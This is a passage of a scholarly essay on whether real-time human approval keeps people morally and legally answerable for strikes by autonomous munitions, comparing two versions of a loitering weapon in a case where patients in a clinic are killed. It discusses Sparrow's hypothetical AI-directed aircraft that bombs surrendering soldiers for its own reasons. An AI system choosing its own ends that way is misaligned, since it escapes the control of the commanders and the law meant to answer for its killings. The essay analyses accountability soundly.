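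An operator who has time, information and training may still be unable to refuse. Douer and Meyer describe people whose organisation gives them a duty without the authority to carry it out. Operators who are allowed to refuse may still fear the consequences. Douer and Meyer note that bank employees who review fraud alerts worry about their reputation and their supervisor's trust. An officer who blocks a strike on a radar that is later used to shoot down a friendly aircraft has much more to fear, although an officer who lets a bad strike go ahead may also be blamed. Kahn and colleagues point out that if commanders write standing procedures instructing staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the commanders are at fault.

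A high approval rate doesn't show whether these conditions hold, since good software and frightened operators both produce one. A force could find out by planting known errors among the proposals during exercises, such as a proposal to strike a radar with a clinic beside it. Suppose one in 20 proposals is wrong and two operators each refuse 5% of what they see. They would have the same refusal rate and the same score for influence, but an operator who refuses at random would catch about one planted error in 20, while a careful one might catch 19.

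## Whether real-time input keeps the user morally answerable

An operator who catches 19 out of every 20 planted errors clearly affects which strikes go ahead. This does not settle whether that operator is the right person to answer for the strikes, or whether someone who launched version B and then left could answer for them just as well.

Much of the philosophical debate responds to a single paper, Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007). It argued that an autonomous weapon could commit what would normally be a war crime and so create a responsibility gap, a term Andreas Matthias had introduced in 2004.

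### Sparrow's argument

Sparrow imagines an aircraft under the direction of a sophisticated artificial intelligence. It bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and are trying to surrender. The aircraft hasn't malfunctioned or mistaken them for fighters. It has reasons, perhaps that guarding prisoners would cost too much, or that the deaths would frighten other soldiers. Sparrow's argument about who should stand trial has five steps:

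1. A side fights justly only if others can fairly hold someone responsible for the deaths it causes.
2. They can't fairly hold the programmers responsible for what such a weapon decides, unless the programmers were negligent.
3. They can't fairly hold the commander responsible, because the commander didn't control the decision.
4. They can't hold the machine responsible, because nobody can punish it.
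5. There is no other plausible candidate, so using such weapons in war is wrong.

The first step is about respect. Sparrow thinks that killing people without anyone accepting responsibility treats them "like vermin", and that the relatives of the dead have a right to know who was responsible and for what reasons. Responsibility also matters in practice, since nobody can prosecute a war crime without knowing who committed it. Sparrow allows that accidents sometimes leave nobody to blame, but objects to weapons that typically leave nobody to blame.

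Programmers escape responsibility in two ways. They may have warned the buyer that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong targets, in which case the buyer takes on that risk. If the weapon learns from experience, its decisions may also depend as much on what it has learned as on its original program. Sparrow compares the programmers to parents, whom we don't hold responsible for what their children do after leaving home.

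The commander is the hardest case. An officer who fires long-range artillery accepts that some shells will land off target, and is responsible for the people they kill. Sparrow grants that a commander who uses autonomous weapons would be responsible in the same way if "autonomous" only meant "unpredictable". But armies buy these weapons because they expect them to choose targets well, so the comparison with inaccurate shells fits poorly. If the machine really chooses, the commander's orders influence what it does without determining it, and at some point blaming the commander becomes unfair.

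Sparrow holds that punishing a machine would have to make it suffer, in a way that could move us to pity. A machine capable of that would be a moral person, so sending it to war would still put a person at risk. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* disputes this reasoning and argues that useful robots will need an internal state, "machine guilt", that prompts them to revise their picture of the world after a mistake, much as guilt prompts people to do after others criticise them. Blaming such a robot might then serve a purpose, but it wouldn't give the relatives an explanation, and a munition that destroys itself has no later behaviour to correct.

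Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who are too independent for their commanders to fully control but understand too little to bear responsibility themselves.

Very little of this applies to the Harpy. Sparrow says that existing autonomous weapons are like other long-range weapons that may go wrong, and version B, which compares radio signals with a library, has no ends of its own. By Sparrow's reasoning, whoever launches it is responsible. But Sparrow also condemns anti-personnel mines, which are far simpler, because nobody who uses them takes responsibility for "who does and does not get killed", and that objection fits version B rather well. Sparrow doesn't explain why it applies to mines and not to artillery, though a gunner at least aims at a place, whereas a mine is set off by whoever happens to come near it.

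### What input adds for a particular strike

Sparrow thought that requiring a person to approve every lethal decision would avoid the problem in the short to medium term, but that military pressure would eventually lead to that person's removal. Advocates of real-time input try to explain why such approval would help.

According to Devitt (2021), in *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, moral responsibility usually requires agency over one's own decisions, knowledge of the circumstances, and the capacity to act as one intends while events unfold. To answer for a strike, a person therefore needs to control it, know what they are doing, and have their own reasons for doing it. Devitt explains that, on one influential account, a responsible agent can reason about the ethics of an action and change course as a result, and nobody has coerced, indoctrinated or manipulated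 them into it.

Supporters of real-time input can argue that a human act directed at a particular target supplies all three for that attack, and that a human act at launch does not.

| What answering requires | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Over whether the munition hits this radar | Over whether it might hit some radar in the area |
| Knowledge | Which radar it is, and what the screen shows around it | The type of radar, the area and the time limit |
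| Reasons | Why this radar was worth hitting here and now | Why such a search was worth its risks |

Versions A and B differ most clearly in how much control the operator has. On one demanding definition, a person controls an outcome if it would happen in every relevantly similar situation in which they gave the order, and in none in which they didn't. The operator of version A comes close to meeting this definition. The operator of version B can prevent every strike by not launching, but the same launch in similar conditions might have led to a strike on another radar or on none.

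Timing affects control too. Devitt compares an expert archer, who waits for a lull in the wind before shooting, with a novice who shoots rashly and may hit anything. Even the expert loses control once the arrow is in the air, and the longer the flight, the more can go wrong. The operator of version A gives the last input a few seconds before impact, while the operator of version B may give it an hour before.

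Real-time input is less certain to give the operator of version A knowledge of the attack, because it only gives them an opportunity to look. If they click without checking the street, they know which emitter they have attacked but almost nothing else about the attack.

It is harder to notice when an operator fails the requirement of having their own reasons. Suppose the software draws a box around the radar and the operator approves the strike because the software is nearly always right. This may be a good reason to trust the software, just as a patient can have good reason to follow a doctor's advice, but it is not a reason for this particular strike. If asked about the clinic, the operator could only describe the software's record, and the operator of version B could say much the same about the munition. A person giving real-time input therefore has their own reason for a particular strike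 only if they have considered that strike.

### Whether anyone has to act during the attack

Several philosophers deny that there is a responsibility gap for real-time input to fill. In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, Simpson and Müller (2015) accept that sometimes nobody is fully responsible for a harm. Their example is the murder of James Bulger, a British toddler, by two ten-year-old boys in 1993, assuming that the boys' parents couldn't reasonably have foreseen it. By contrast, Joseph Kony, the leader of the Lord's Resistance Army, armed abducted children and led them into operations in which unjust killings were likely. Simpson and Müller think that he and the adult lieutenants who took part are responsible for those killings, however independently the children acted. Similarly, it is negligent to give a learner driver the keys and let them drive off alone, even if they are nearly competent.

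Others reach a similar conclusion for different reasons. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) argues that the commander has control because they could have chosen not to activate the weapon, and that its errors are foreseeable because everyone knows it will act without supervision. In a doctoral thesis, Porter assigns responsibility to the people who delegated a task to the system, even if they later lost control of it and no longer knew what it was doing. He also blames them if the delegation served no purpose that justified the risk. Miller (2025) adds politicians who knew, or should have known, how unpredictable a weapon was, and thinks designers, manufacturers and operators with that knowledge share the responsibility.

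A soldier who buries a mine on a path does not choose its victims and may be asleep when it kills a farmer, but most people would still hold the soldier at least partly answerable for the death.

Wood (2026), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, goes further and argues that people can keep control of a weapon that nobody can contact after launch. Wood's example is an anti-tank weapon that can tell tanks from cars but not from heavy farm machinery. A user who knows this can keep it away from farmland, or send it at night, when farmers are at home and the tanks are still in the field. On this view, who sets the weapon's rules matters more than whether a person is present when it fires. Wood assumes that users act in good faith.

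One of Wood's own examples shows what this kind of control leaves out. Someone who fires a rifle blindly into the air has no control over where each bullet lands, but does control the rifle, and uses it with gross negligence. That seems right. The shooter has to answer for firing and, if a bullet kills a neighbour, for the death as well, but can't explain why that particular neighbour was killed.

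In Miller's view, a weapon can be unacceptable even when there is no responsibility gap. Miller thinks somebody is always responsible for a reckless deployment, but would still prohibit weapons that nobody can override, because only people can understand moral principles and act on them. Miller finds it hard to see why anyone would design a weapon without an override. One obvious reason is that an enemy could jam the link an override depends on, though that may not be a good enough reason.

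### Answerable, but perhaps not to blame

The user of version B might have a good answer. Simpson and Müller develop one from engineering, where designers work to a "tolerance level", the degree of reliability that a system morally or legally has to meet. If a bridge collapses under a load it should have carried, the user, the engineer or the regulator is to blame, but if it collapses in a once-in-300-years flood, perhaps nobody is, because building for such a flood would have wasted resources needed elsewhere.

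For some products, a single failure doesn't show whether the product was reliable enough. Simpson and Müller suppose that a malaria drug may acceptably cause hallucinations in one patient in 1,000. We can't tell from one hallucinating patient whether the drug meets that standard. The company that sells it remains responsible for the harm, and may owe compensation, but it isn't to blame if selling the drug was justified.

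They apply this to weapons. In principle, it could be permissible to use a robot that attacks one civilian for every 100 combatants, and then nobody would be to blame for those civilian deaths. They require that the robots put civilians at less risk than human forces would, and that the remaining risk be as low as technologically feasible.

Simpson and Müller also consider whether it is fair for an army to remove the risk to its own soldiers while enemy civilians continue to bear some. If 20 million people each face a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying, 40 deaths are expected. A policy that removes the risk for half of them and cuts it to 1 in a million for the other half lowers the expected deaths to 10. The benefit is unequal, but everybody is safer, and Simpson and Müller think the half still at risk could reasonably accept the policy if no equal one was available.

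This is a serious defence of version B wherever the facts support it. But their second condition counts against version B if the air force has version A and using it would put the patients at less risk, because launching version B then doesn't reduce the risk as far as is feasible. Their argument also depends on comparing the civilians a robot would kill with those that soldiers would have killed in its place, which is difficult to do in the middle of a war.

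### Answering for a risk and answering for a killing

A defender of real-time input can accept nearly all of this and still hold that answering for the launch differs from answering for the strike. The user of version B can answer the patients' relatives only by citing a policy, and that answer would be the same if the munition had struck near a different clinic, or near none.

Suppose ten operators launch version B over ten similar districts after equally careful planning, and one of the munitions kills patients in a clinic. All ten took the same risk for the same reasons. The unlucky one may feel far worse and may owe the relatives an apology, but can only offer them a justification that the other nine could also give. Now suppose ten operators use version A, and each sees a radar beside a clinic. Nine wait for the radar to move. The tenth strikes, and has to explain a decision that the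 others refused to make.

Some philosophers who defend the commander's responsibility accept this distinction. They hold that a commander who sends out an autonomous weapon controls the risk, but not which target it hits, and so is answerable for taking the risk. They compare the commander to the leader of a mountain rescue team who orders a dangerous rescue in which the climber and a ranger die. The leader must answer for the order, even if it was right to give it.

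This distinction should not be given too much weight, though. Suppose a killer with two captives starts a machine that kills one of them at random. The killer clearly has to answer for the death, and not only for a risk. The killer wanted a death and was certain to get one, whereas the user of version B wants to destroy a radar and hopes that no civilians are near it. But the cases become more alike as civilian deaths become more likely. If intelligence shows that the enemy parks every radar in the district beside a clinic or a school, the user of version B knows roughly what will happen, and it hardly matters which building is beside the radar that is hit.

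The distinction is also weaker when the user knows that only one radar is working in the area. That user can explain the choice of radar even if no human acts during the flight, though the explanation may be out of date by the time of the strike.

So somebody can be answerable for a strike without real-time input, though such input is usually necessary for anyone to have a current reason for that particular strike. How much that reason matters depends on where the weapon is used. Over open sea, "we were attacking warships" is probably a sufficient explanation. In a district with clinics, there was something specific to consider before striking, and nobody did so with version B.

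### Accepting responsibility in advance

In *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens (2013) propose a different solution. They accept Sparrow's hardest case, a robot that chooses its own ends and can't suffer, but add that no existing military robot is like this. They suggest that if an army ever had such robots, a president or general could publicly agree beforehand to take the blame and the praise for whatever the robots did. They call this "blank check" responsibility, and accepting it would be a condition of holding the office.

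The person who signs need not have caused the killing in any other way. Champagne and Tonkens point out that people create such connections by convention all the time. The word "chair" refers to chairs only because speakers use it that way. Similarly, a ship's captain accepts blame for what the ship's officers do even when nobody can trace it to anything the captain did.

Champagne and Tonkens admit that this resembles scapegoating, but reply that a scapegoat has no say, whereas the general gives informed consent and is free to refuse. If nobody will sign, they argue, nobody should use the robots. They also expect the signature to make leaders more careful. They think people learn from watching their predecessors take the punishment, which is their answer to the cynical objection that a new volunteer will come forward after each disaster.

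Their proposal is better at establishing who must answer for a launch than at explaining why it happened. Someone who guarantees a friend's loan has to pay if the friend defaults, which is fair because the guarantor agreed to it, but the guarantor may have no idea why the friend stopped paying. A general who has signed for 5,000 launches may likewise be unable to tell the relatives why a particular one happened. An advance control directive would at least show them what conditions the commander had set.

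For version B, the main benefit of such a signature would be political, since whoever knowingly launches the munition is already answerable. A signature from senior leadership would make it harder for an army to let the blame fall on a lieutenant.

Reed, in *Accountability for the Taking of Human Life with LAWS in War*, defends a related idea, "imputed accountability", which means holding a person or institution accountable for an act they may not have committed. Reed thinks the world needs this because individual accountability doesn't cover everything autonomous weapons do, investigations are unreliable and governments can't agree on rules. Reed admits that the chances of getting it are tiny.

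Reed understands accountability as standing answerable before others, which is hard to apply to the clinic case. Reed cites the legal philosopher Anthony Duff, who holds that people answer to the law for what they do to one another because they belong to the same community, typically a state. The operator and the patients are on opposite sides of a war. The relatives can fairly demand an explanation, but neither a general's promise to his or her own government nor real-time input gives them anywhere to demand it.

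### When input points to the wrong person

A click at a recorded time makes the operator easy to identify, so they can be blamed unfairly. Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for the position of an operator who takes the blame when a complicated system fails, although they had little control over it. Just as a car's crumple zone collapses to protect the passengers, the operator takes the blame in a way that protects the system and the people responsible for it.

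Devitt applies the idea to soldiers. Armies like to describe their people as good apples, with the occasional bad or mad one. A bad apple is to blame for a crime, while a mad apple isn't responsible in the same way. Devitt suggests a fourth kind, the "cooked" apple, a sane and decent soldier whom a confusing stream of information has put in the crumple zone.

Suppose the operator with 120 proposals an hour sees only close-ups of antennas and approves the strike beside the clinic. Investigators later find a record of who approved it and when. But the operator couldn't see the clinic, had 30 seconds at most, and was relying on software that is usually right, so they had control, knowledge and a reason only on paper. Without the recorded approval, the inquiry might have begun with the commander who set the workload or the officials who bought the console. Requiring human input may therefore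 have made the blame less fair.

An operator who realises that they can't check the proposals but keeps approving them is answerable for doing so, provided that refusing is a real option. However, experiments on advice from machines suggest that many people wouldn't notice the need to refuse.

Responsibility also doesn't have to fall on one person. Miller describes a drone strike in which a soldier reports a man digging, analysts conclude from pictures that he is planting a bomb, a commander gives the order and an operator fires. In Miller's view, each is responsible for their own contribution, and all are jointly responsible for the death. If software replaces the analysts, it can't take over their share, because software can't be morally responsible. Their share presumably passes to the people who chose the software, tested it and decided how far operators should rely on it. A rule that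 requires only a click from the operator doesn't identify those people.

Deception causes a different kind of failure. Devitt imagines a soldier in a tank who is about to fire at a building when a usually reliable data feed shows civilians walking past. An enemy has secretly taken over the feed and is faking the civilians on the screen. By coincidence, real civilians are there too. The soldier's belief that civilians are present is true and well supported, but it isn't knowledge, because the screen would have shown the same thing if the street had been empty.

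In the reverse case, the enemy or a software fault shows the operator of version A yesterday's empty street. The operator looks carefully, considers the risk, marks the radar and kills the patients in the clinic. The operator gave real-time input, and did so as well as anyone could. They remain answerable, since others can still ask why they struck, but they have a good excuse if they had no reason to doubt the picture. The blame then lies with whoever forged the picture or failed to maintain the system.

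In 2007, when fighter pilots were about to get displays on which software would mark each aircraft as friend or foe, Sparrow asked whether a pilot who fired because of a wrong label would still be responsible. A sensible answer is that the pilot has to account for relying on the label, and the people who supplied it have to account for the label itself.

The same weakness can go unnoticed when an operator is lucky. An operator who approves a strike without looking, on a morning when the clinic happens to be closed, kills no patients and will probably never be questioned. But they had no more justification for approving the strike than an operator whose carelessness killed patients.

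### Tracking and tracing

In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for meaningful control, without assuming that somebody has to press a button. Wood quotes and criticises these conditions.

**Tracking** requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances. If the presence of patients is a reason not to strike, the system should behave differently when patients are present. **Tracing** requires that people can trace what the system does to at least one person, such as a designer, commander or operator, who properly understands what the weapon can do and what is morally at stake when it does it.

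Neither condition mentions real-time input. The table applies them to five arrangements.

| Arrangement | Real-time input | Tracking | Tracing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version B in a desert, with a camera that makes it break off near people | No | Largely met | Met, if the commander knows the camera's limits |
| Version B over a district with clinics, sensing only radio signals | No | Missed | Possibly met |
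| Version A, with an operator who has searched the street | Yes | Met | Met |
| Version A, with four seconds to approve a close-up of the antenna | Yes | Missed | Doubtful |
| A person who fires whenever a light bulb comes on | Yes | Missed | Missed, unless someone else understands the system |

In the desert case, designers and planners have arranged for the munition to respond to the reason that matters most, and the person who chose to use it understands that arrangement. In the fourth row, a person acts just before the strike, but the clinic would not have changed what either the person or the machine did. The operator who has searched the street meets the tracking condition by noticing what the munition can't detect.

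Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven concluded that autonomous weapons would probably fail the tracking condition, because they can't follow the reasoning that the law of war requires or adapt well enough to their surroundings. Wood objects that the condition is too demanding. A thermostat set to 72°F doesn't respond to moral reasons, so it will keep an office at that temperature even if a visiting colleague gets ill from the cold. Wood says that the thermostat is still under its owner's control, and that an owner who forgets the colleague has failed morally but hasn't lost control of the thermostat. International law also doesn't require a weapon to respond to reasons.

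Wood is right that someone can have control over a device and fail to use it well, but the example is less helpful for deciding what kind of control we should want over weapons. An owner who remembers the colleague can get up and change the setting, and the colleague can complain. Wood also considers an owner who can change the setting only in the morning, which is closer to version B, and says that this owner still has control. That may be so, but this owner can't act on anything learned later that day. This limitation hardly matters in an office, but it is exactly what the tracking condition is meant to detect in a munition with an hour of fuel over a town.

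Tracing can succeed too easily under these conditions, because someone in a large defence ministry will nearly always have understood the weapon properly. If that person wrote a careful warning that the commander never read, people can trace the weapon's design to someone with moral understanding, but not the decision to use it over the district. The person who decides to use the weapon has to be the one who understands it, or at least to have spoken with that person.

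### What the input secures

Amoroso and Tamburrini observe that states agree that humans must retain responsibility for the use of force, but that their agreement stops there. Real-time input gives this principle some content. After the strike beside the clinic, there is an identifiable person who directed or approved an attack on that radar at a known time, could have withheld the input, and so has a decision to explain.

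Operators may explain their decision badly, or they may explain it well and show that the fault lies elsewhere. An operator in the moral crumple zone can say, "I had 30 seconds, the picture left out the street, and my commander had told us to keep up with the software." Investigators who listen then know whom to question about the workload, the camera and the order. But investigators who are looking for a culprit can use the operator's click to assign blame and stop there.

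With version B, the questions start with the decision to launch. They can still be searching questions about the district, the time limit and the warnings in the test reports, and a commander who planned carelessly may deserve more blame than any operator of version A. But if the planning was careful, everyone involved can justify their own part. No one can be asked to justify endangering the people in the clinic next to this radar, because no one ever decided that the radar was worth that danger.

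## Whether real-time input keeps someone legally responsible

To convict anyone for the strike beside the clinic, prosecutors must identify a crime and a defendant and prove the defendant's state of mind. The other side can hold the attacking state responsible by showing only that a rule was broken and that the breach is attributable to the state. Carelessness therefore counts for much more against states than against individuals, whichever version of the munition the air force used.

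Both kinds of claim depend on what international humanitarian law (IHL) requires of an attacker. Lawyers disagree about whether IHL already requires a person to judge each attack.

### Whether Article 57 requires a human analyst

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, on precautions, requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to verify the target, limit civilian harm and refrain from disproportionate attacks.

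The ICRC argues that states and armed groups are abstract entities, so the law takes effect only through what people decide and do. Machines may carry out technical tasks, but a person must determine whether the attack is lawful and whether the machine's work is good enough to rely on. In a submission to the United Nations, the ICRC says more generally that IHL "requires individuals to make legal determinations" and that those individuals remain accountable for them.

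Jensen (2020), in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, argues that Article 57 requires an analysis but doesn't require a human to carry it out. In Jensen's view, a machine may do the work if it does it well enough, and the standard should be the "best application possible" rather than the "best application humanly possible". Jensen quotes Paul Ney, then the US Department of Defense's general counsel, who said in 2019 that the treaties seek to protect civilians, and that human control is a means of doing so rather than an aim in itself. Jensen adds that the governments meeting in Geneva have never agreed that the law requires a person to take part in selecting and engaging targets. Greece and Germany have said that the law requires some human control. Britain prefers safeguards throughout a weapon's life and doubts that concentrating on "critical" functions would be enough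 to ensure control. Wood (2025) makes the related argument that the principle of distinction regulates how people use weapons, not the weapons themselves.

Jensen also looks at the negotiations over the article in the 1970s, when Switzerland complained that the words "those who plan or decide" might burden junior officers with duties that belonged to the high command. Several other delegations agreed, but most wanted a single provision for all situations, including close combat, where a junior officer may have to decide the fate of civilians. Jensen concludes that the phrase covers everyone from the person who fires to the senior commanders and the people who develop and approve a weapon, and that autonomous weapons therefore leave no accountability gap.

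That history supports the ICRC better than it supports Jensen. The delegations argued about which people the duty should bind, and assumed that it bound people. Diplomats in the 1970s admittedly had little reason to rule out something they hadn't imagined, and parts of the text do support Jensen. Only one paragraph mentions planners and deciders. Elsewhere the wording is impersonal, so that "constant care shall be taken" and an attack "shall be cancelled or suspended". A munition that broke off its dive when it detected civilians would arguably satisfy the duty to cancel or suspend. But Jensen goes too far in counting the weapon itself among those who share responsibility for an attack. Governments in Geneva agree that accountability can't be transferred to machines, so if a munition fails to take a precaution, some person or state must be responsible for the failure.

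Shany (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, has a different reason for caution. IHL permits force against legitimate targets but doesn't oblige anyone to use it, so Shany thinks the capacity to go beyond the strict letter of the law is central to regulating war. The operator in version A could spare a radar crew whom the law allows the air force to kill. Kevin Jon Heller (2023) had already rejected a similar argument in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*. Heller accepts that soldiers may show such mercy but calls it an ethical choice, since IHL doesn't require them to spare a combatant who is a lawful target.

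The disagreement over Article 57 may matter little in the clinic case. Jensen holds that states may not use an autonomous weapon that can't apply the precautions, and that every autonomous weapon must be able to cancel an attack based on evidence it receives or gathers itself. Version B senses only radio signals, so it can't detect the patients. For the attack to be lawful, a person had to weigh the danger to them before launch, which is also the ICRC's position.

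Neither reading requires real-time input for every attack. The ICRC places the human assessment at activation and compares this to the treaty rules on mines. Under those rules, several duties that normally govern attacks apply when someone lays the mine. The user of version B has to allow for every reasonably foreseeable change between launch and strike. The launch is unlawful if nobody could make that assessment with any confidence. It may also be unlawful if version A was a feasible and safer choice.

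### The operator's state of mind

A war crime has a material element, which is the forbidden act or result, and a mental element, which is what the accused intended or knew. In the clinic case, the better charge is launching an attack knowing that it would cause civilian harm clearly excessive in relation to the military advantage. The crime of intentionally attacking a hospital doesn't fit, because in both versions the air force was attacking radars and the munition hit a radar.

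Lawyers distinguish several states of mind. An operator who wants the patients to die acts with intent, and one who is virtually certain that the strike will kill them acts with knowledge. An operator who realises that patients might be there and strikes anyway is reckless. One who never considers that possibility, though a reasonable person would have, is negligent. The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, generally requires intent and knowledge from the person who carries out an attack. According to Heller, recklessness sometimes suffices under customary international law, the unwritten law that binds states generally, but negligence does not.

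An honest mistake is a defence because it rules out the mental element. An operator who believes that the building is an empty warehouse can't know that the strike will kill patients. The court has to establish what the operator actually believed, whether or not the belief was reasonable. In Heller's example, a soldier who destroys an ambulance after honestly taking it for an enemy tank has committed no war crime, even if the mistake was grossly negligent. Judges don't have to accept a defendant's word, though, and may doubt that the defendant really held a very unreasonable belief.

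Another of Heller's examples resembles version B. A soldier fires a rocket at an ammunition depot, believing only a few civilians are there, and dozens more arrive while the rocket is in the air. The soldier isn't guilty of a war crime, because the crime depends on what the soldier expected when firing.

In *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a report for the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, Bo, Bruun and Boulanin (2022) point out that states have not agreed on an international definition of the war crime of indiscriminate attack, and that failing to take precautions isn't in itself an international crime. An operator can therefore break Article 57 without committing any crime that an international court could try. The operator's own armed forces may still act against the operator. Jensen cites the legal scholar Laura Dickinson, who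 recommends administrative inquiries and sanctions because they don't require proof of intent, as most crimes do.

People other than the operator can also be prosecuted. Heller imagines an autonomous weapon that confuses police uniforms with military ones and kills a group of policemen. The officer who activated it didn't know that it couldn't tell them apart, but the programmer who tested it did. A court couldn't convict the officer but could convict the programmer of aiding and abetting. Critics of autonomous weapons often worry that so many people build and use them that no one will be held responsible. Heller replies that having more people involved also makes it more likely that at least one of them knew enough to be guilty.

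Heller concedes that it can be hard to prove that anyone knew what an unpredictable weapon would do. But an operator who keeps using a weapon after it has attacked the wrong things can hardly claim not to have known. Version B is predictable in one respect, because everyone who launches it knows, or could easily find out, that it can't detect a clinic.

### The commander's responsibility for subordinates

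A commander who orders a strike knowing that it will cause clearly excessive civilian deaths can be directly guilty of a crime. Command responsibility is a separate doctrine about failing to control other people. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, it applies only if forces under the commander's effective command and control committed a crime, and the commander knew or "should have known" of it and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish it. For civilian superiors, such as executives at a defence company, prosecutors must show that the superior knew of the crime or consciously disregarded clear information about it.

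"Should have known" is a negligence standard, so carelessness can make a commander guilty but not an operator. But the doctrine applies only if a subordinate has committed a crime, and according to Heller, nearly all scholars agree that a weapon isn't a subordinate. If version B kills the patients and nobody involved had a guilty state of mind, there is no crime that the commander should have prevented.

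The same is true of version A if the operator made an honest mistake. If a commander gives one operator 120 proposals an hour, the operator will miss clinics because there is no time to look for them, and these mistakes will usually be honest. The workload therefore causes the deaths and also helps protect both the operator and the commander from prosecution for a war crime, unless the commander knew what would happen.

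Prosecutors can establish command responsibility without identifying by name the subordinate who committed the crime. In the case of Naser Orić, a trial chamber of the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held in 2006 that it was enough to show that the culprits belonged to a unit under the superior's control. Heller therefore thinks that autonomous weapons create a special gap in command responsibility only in the very rare case where the guilty person is unknown and belongs to no chain of command, military or civilian.

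*Legal Accountability for AI-Driven Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a post published by the Lieber Institute, West Point's centre for the law of war, proposes applying the doctrine to the weapons themselves. Commanders would be liable if they expected, or should have expected, a weapon to break the law, and did too little to stop it. This would push them to study how reliable a weapon is, monitor it and step in when risks appear. According to the post, no new treaty would be needed.

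That last claim is doubtful. The same post acknowledges that command responsibility presupposes control over subordinates and "fails" when applied to autonomous weapons. If a court dropped the requirement that a subordinate committed a crime, it would in effect create a new offence of using a weapon carelessly. Courts shouldn't invent crimes after the event, so states would have to agree on the offence first.

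The proposal is much better as a model for new law. It would cover a commander who launched version B over a district without checking a map for clinics. It wouldn't require an operator to approve every strike, since nobody expects a commander of troops to approve every shot. But a commander can usually order troops to stop, and nobody can order version B to stop once it has lost its link. A rule that closely followed the comparison with troops would require commanders to justify giving up the power to call off an attack.

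### The state's responsibility

The rules on state responsibility come from articles that the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, completed in 2001. The articles aren't binding in themselves, but lawyers widely accept that they reflect customary law. A state is responsible for an act or omission that breaks one of its international obligations and is attributable to it. Attribution is easy to establish in both versions because the operators and commanders belong to the state's armed forces.

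The articles contain no general requirement of fault. As Bo and colleagues explain, whether intention or carelessness matters depends on the rule the state is accused of breaking. Lawyers disagree about whether it matters for distinction. The treaty provides that civilians "shall not be the object of attack", and some lawyers read this as covering only deliberate attacks. The dispute doesn't affect the clinic case, because the radar was a lawful target, but it could determine the outcome if version B mistook an airport's radar for a missile radar.

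Proportionality depends on the harm that the attacker should have expected, so even a large number of unforeseeable deaths wouldn't make an attack disproportionate. A breach of the rule on precautions is much easier to establish, because a state breaks that rule if its forces failed to do something feasible to protect civilians. Some experts would ask what a reasonable commander would have done with the information available, though lawyers still debate this standard.

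Governments disagree about legal responsibility for malfunctions. The United States holds that unintended harm from an accident or equipment failure is not in itself a violation of IHL. Switzerland holds that states remain responsible for "unlawful acts and resulting harm" caused by their autonomous weapons, including through malfunction. The disagreement is narrower than it appears, because the Swiss wording does not specify when a malfunction makes an attack unlawful.

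A state may also have broken its obligations long before the strike. It must train its forces in the law and make legal advisers available to them, and parties to Additional Protocol I must review new weapons. An air force that never taught its officers that version B can't detect buildings might have failed in its duty to train them, although Bo and colleagues found no clear measure of how much training is enough. Criminal law is of little use here, because these failures can occur without anyone intending or expecting harm.

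A state that has broken its obligations must stop any continuing breach, make full reparation for the injury and, if circumstances require, give assurances that it won't repeat the breach. It normally owes these duties to the injured state, not directly to the patients' relatives. According to the Lieber Institute's post, victims who sue for themselves often face rules on state immunity. Even if a case goes ahead, information about the weapon's design and training data may be classified.

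### Who could be convicted for the clinic

The table shows how these rules apply to eight versions of the facts. In all eight, the civilian deaths are assumed to be clearly excessive compared with the value of the radar. If they weren't, even an operator who knew about the patients may have acted lawfully, and the state would be responsible only if its forces failed to take a feasible precaution or broke another rule.

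| What happened | Could a court convict the person of a war crime? | Does the state owe reparation? |
|---|---|---|
| A: the operator recognised the clinic, expected the deaths and struck | Yes | Yes |
| A: the operator suspected a clinic, didn't check and struck | Only if the court accepts recklessness | Very probably |
| A: the clinic was on the screen, but the operator didn't look | No | Probably |
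| A: the operator looked carefully at a picture that was a day old | No | Only if someone should have kept the picture current |
| B: the commander was virtually certain of such deaths and launched | Yes | Yes |
| B: the commander knew of clinics in the area and hoped the munition would miss them | Only if the court accepts recklessness | Very probably |
| B: the commander never checked whether there were clinics | No, unless the commander was aware of the risk | Probably |
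| B: the commander planned carefully, but a clinic opened in a tent that morning | No | Probably not, unless version A was a feasible and safer choice |

The same state of mind leads to nearly the same legal result in both versions, because none of these crimes requires a human act during the flight. The versions differ in how often each state of mind occurs. In version A, an operator who studies the street will find out about the clinic and must then hold fire or strike knowingly. Nobody using version B learns anything after launch, so a court can consider only what people knew beforehand, and they will seldom have been virtually certain that the munition would hit a radar beside a clinic.

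Recklessness is therefore the most plausible charge against the user of version B, who sends the weapon over a district with clinics, knowing that it can't detect them. Whether the charge succeeds depends heavily on the court. Bo's *Countering the "Humans vs. AWS" Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* cites a 2008 decision of the International Criminal Court for the view that war crimes in the conduct of hostilities require direct intent.

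### Heller and Bo on the accountability gap

Bo's article replies to Heller, who argues that an accountability gap is a reason to prohibit autonomous weapons only if it is larger than the gap that already exists. Soldiers also kill civilians by mistake, and usually commit no crime when they do. Heller cites an estimate that misidentification caused 70% of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq. In Heller's view, the important question is whether autonomous weapons will make such errors more often than people do, and critics who expect this tend to ignore how badly people perform under stress.

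Heller also thinks that trying to control a weapon during an attack makes these human weaknesses worse. The alternative is to certify beforehand that the weapon can carry out a particular mission lawfully. People can do this without the time pressure of combat and with less temptation to trust or distrust the machine uncritically.

Bo agrees that human warfare has an accountability gap but argues that no one should accept it as inevitable. The law mostly punishes intended harm, and governments have lacked the will to pursue unintended harm, but both could change. Bo also suspects that armies call deaths "mistakes" to hide failures of the whole targeting process. Bo quotes Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan, who describe how a strike can kill civilians while everyone involved believes somebody else was at fault. The analyst who estimated the casualties blames the commander for demanding an unrealistic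 figure, and the commander blames the intelligence.

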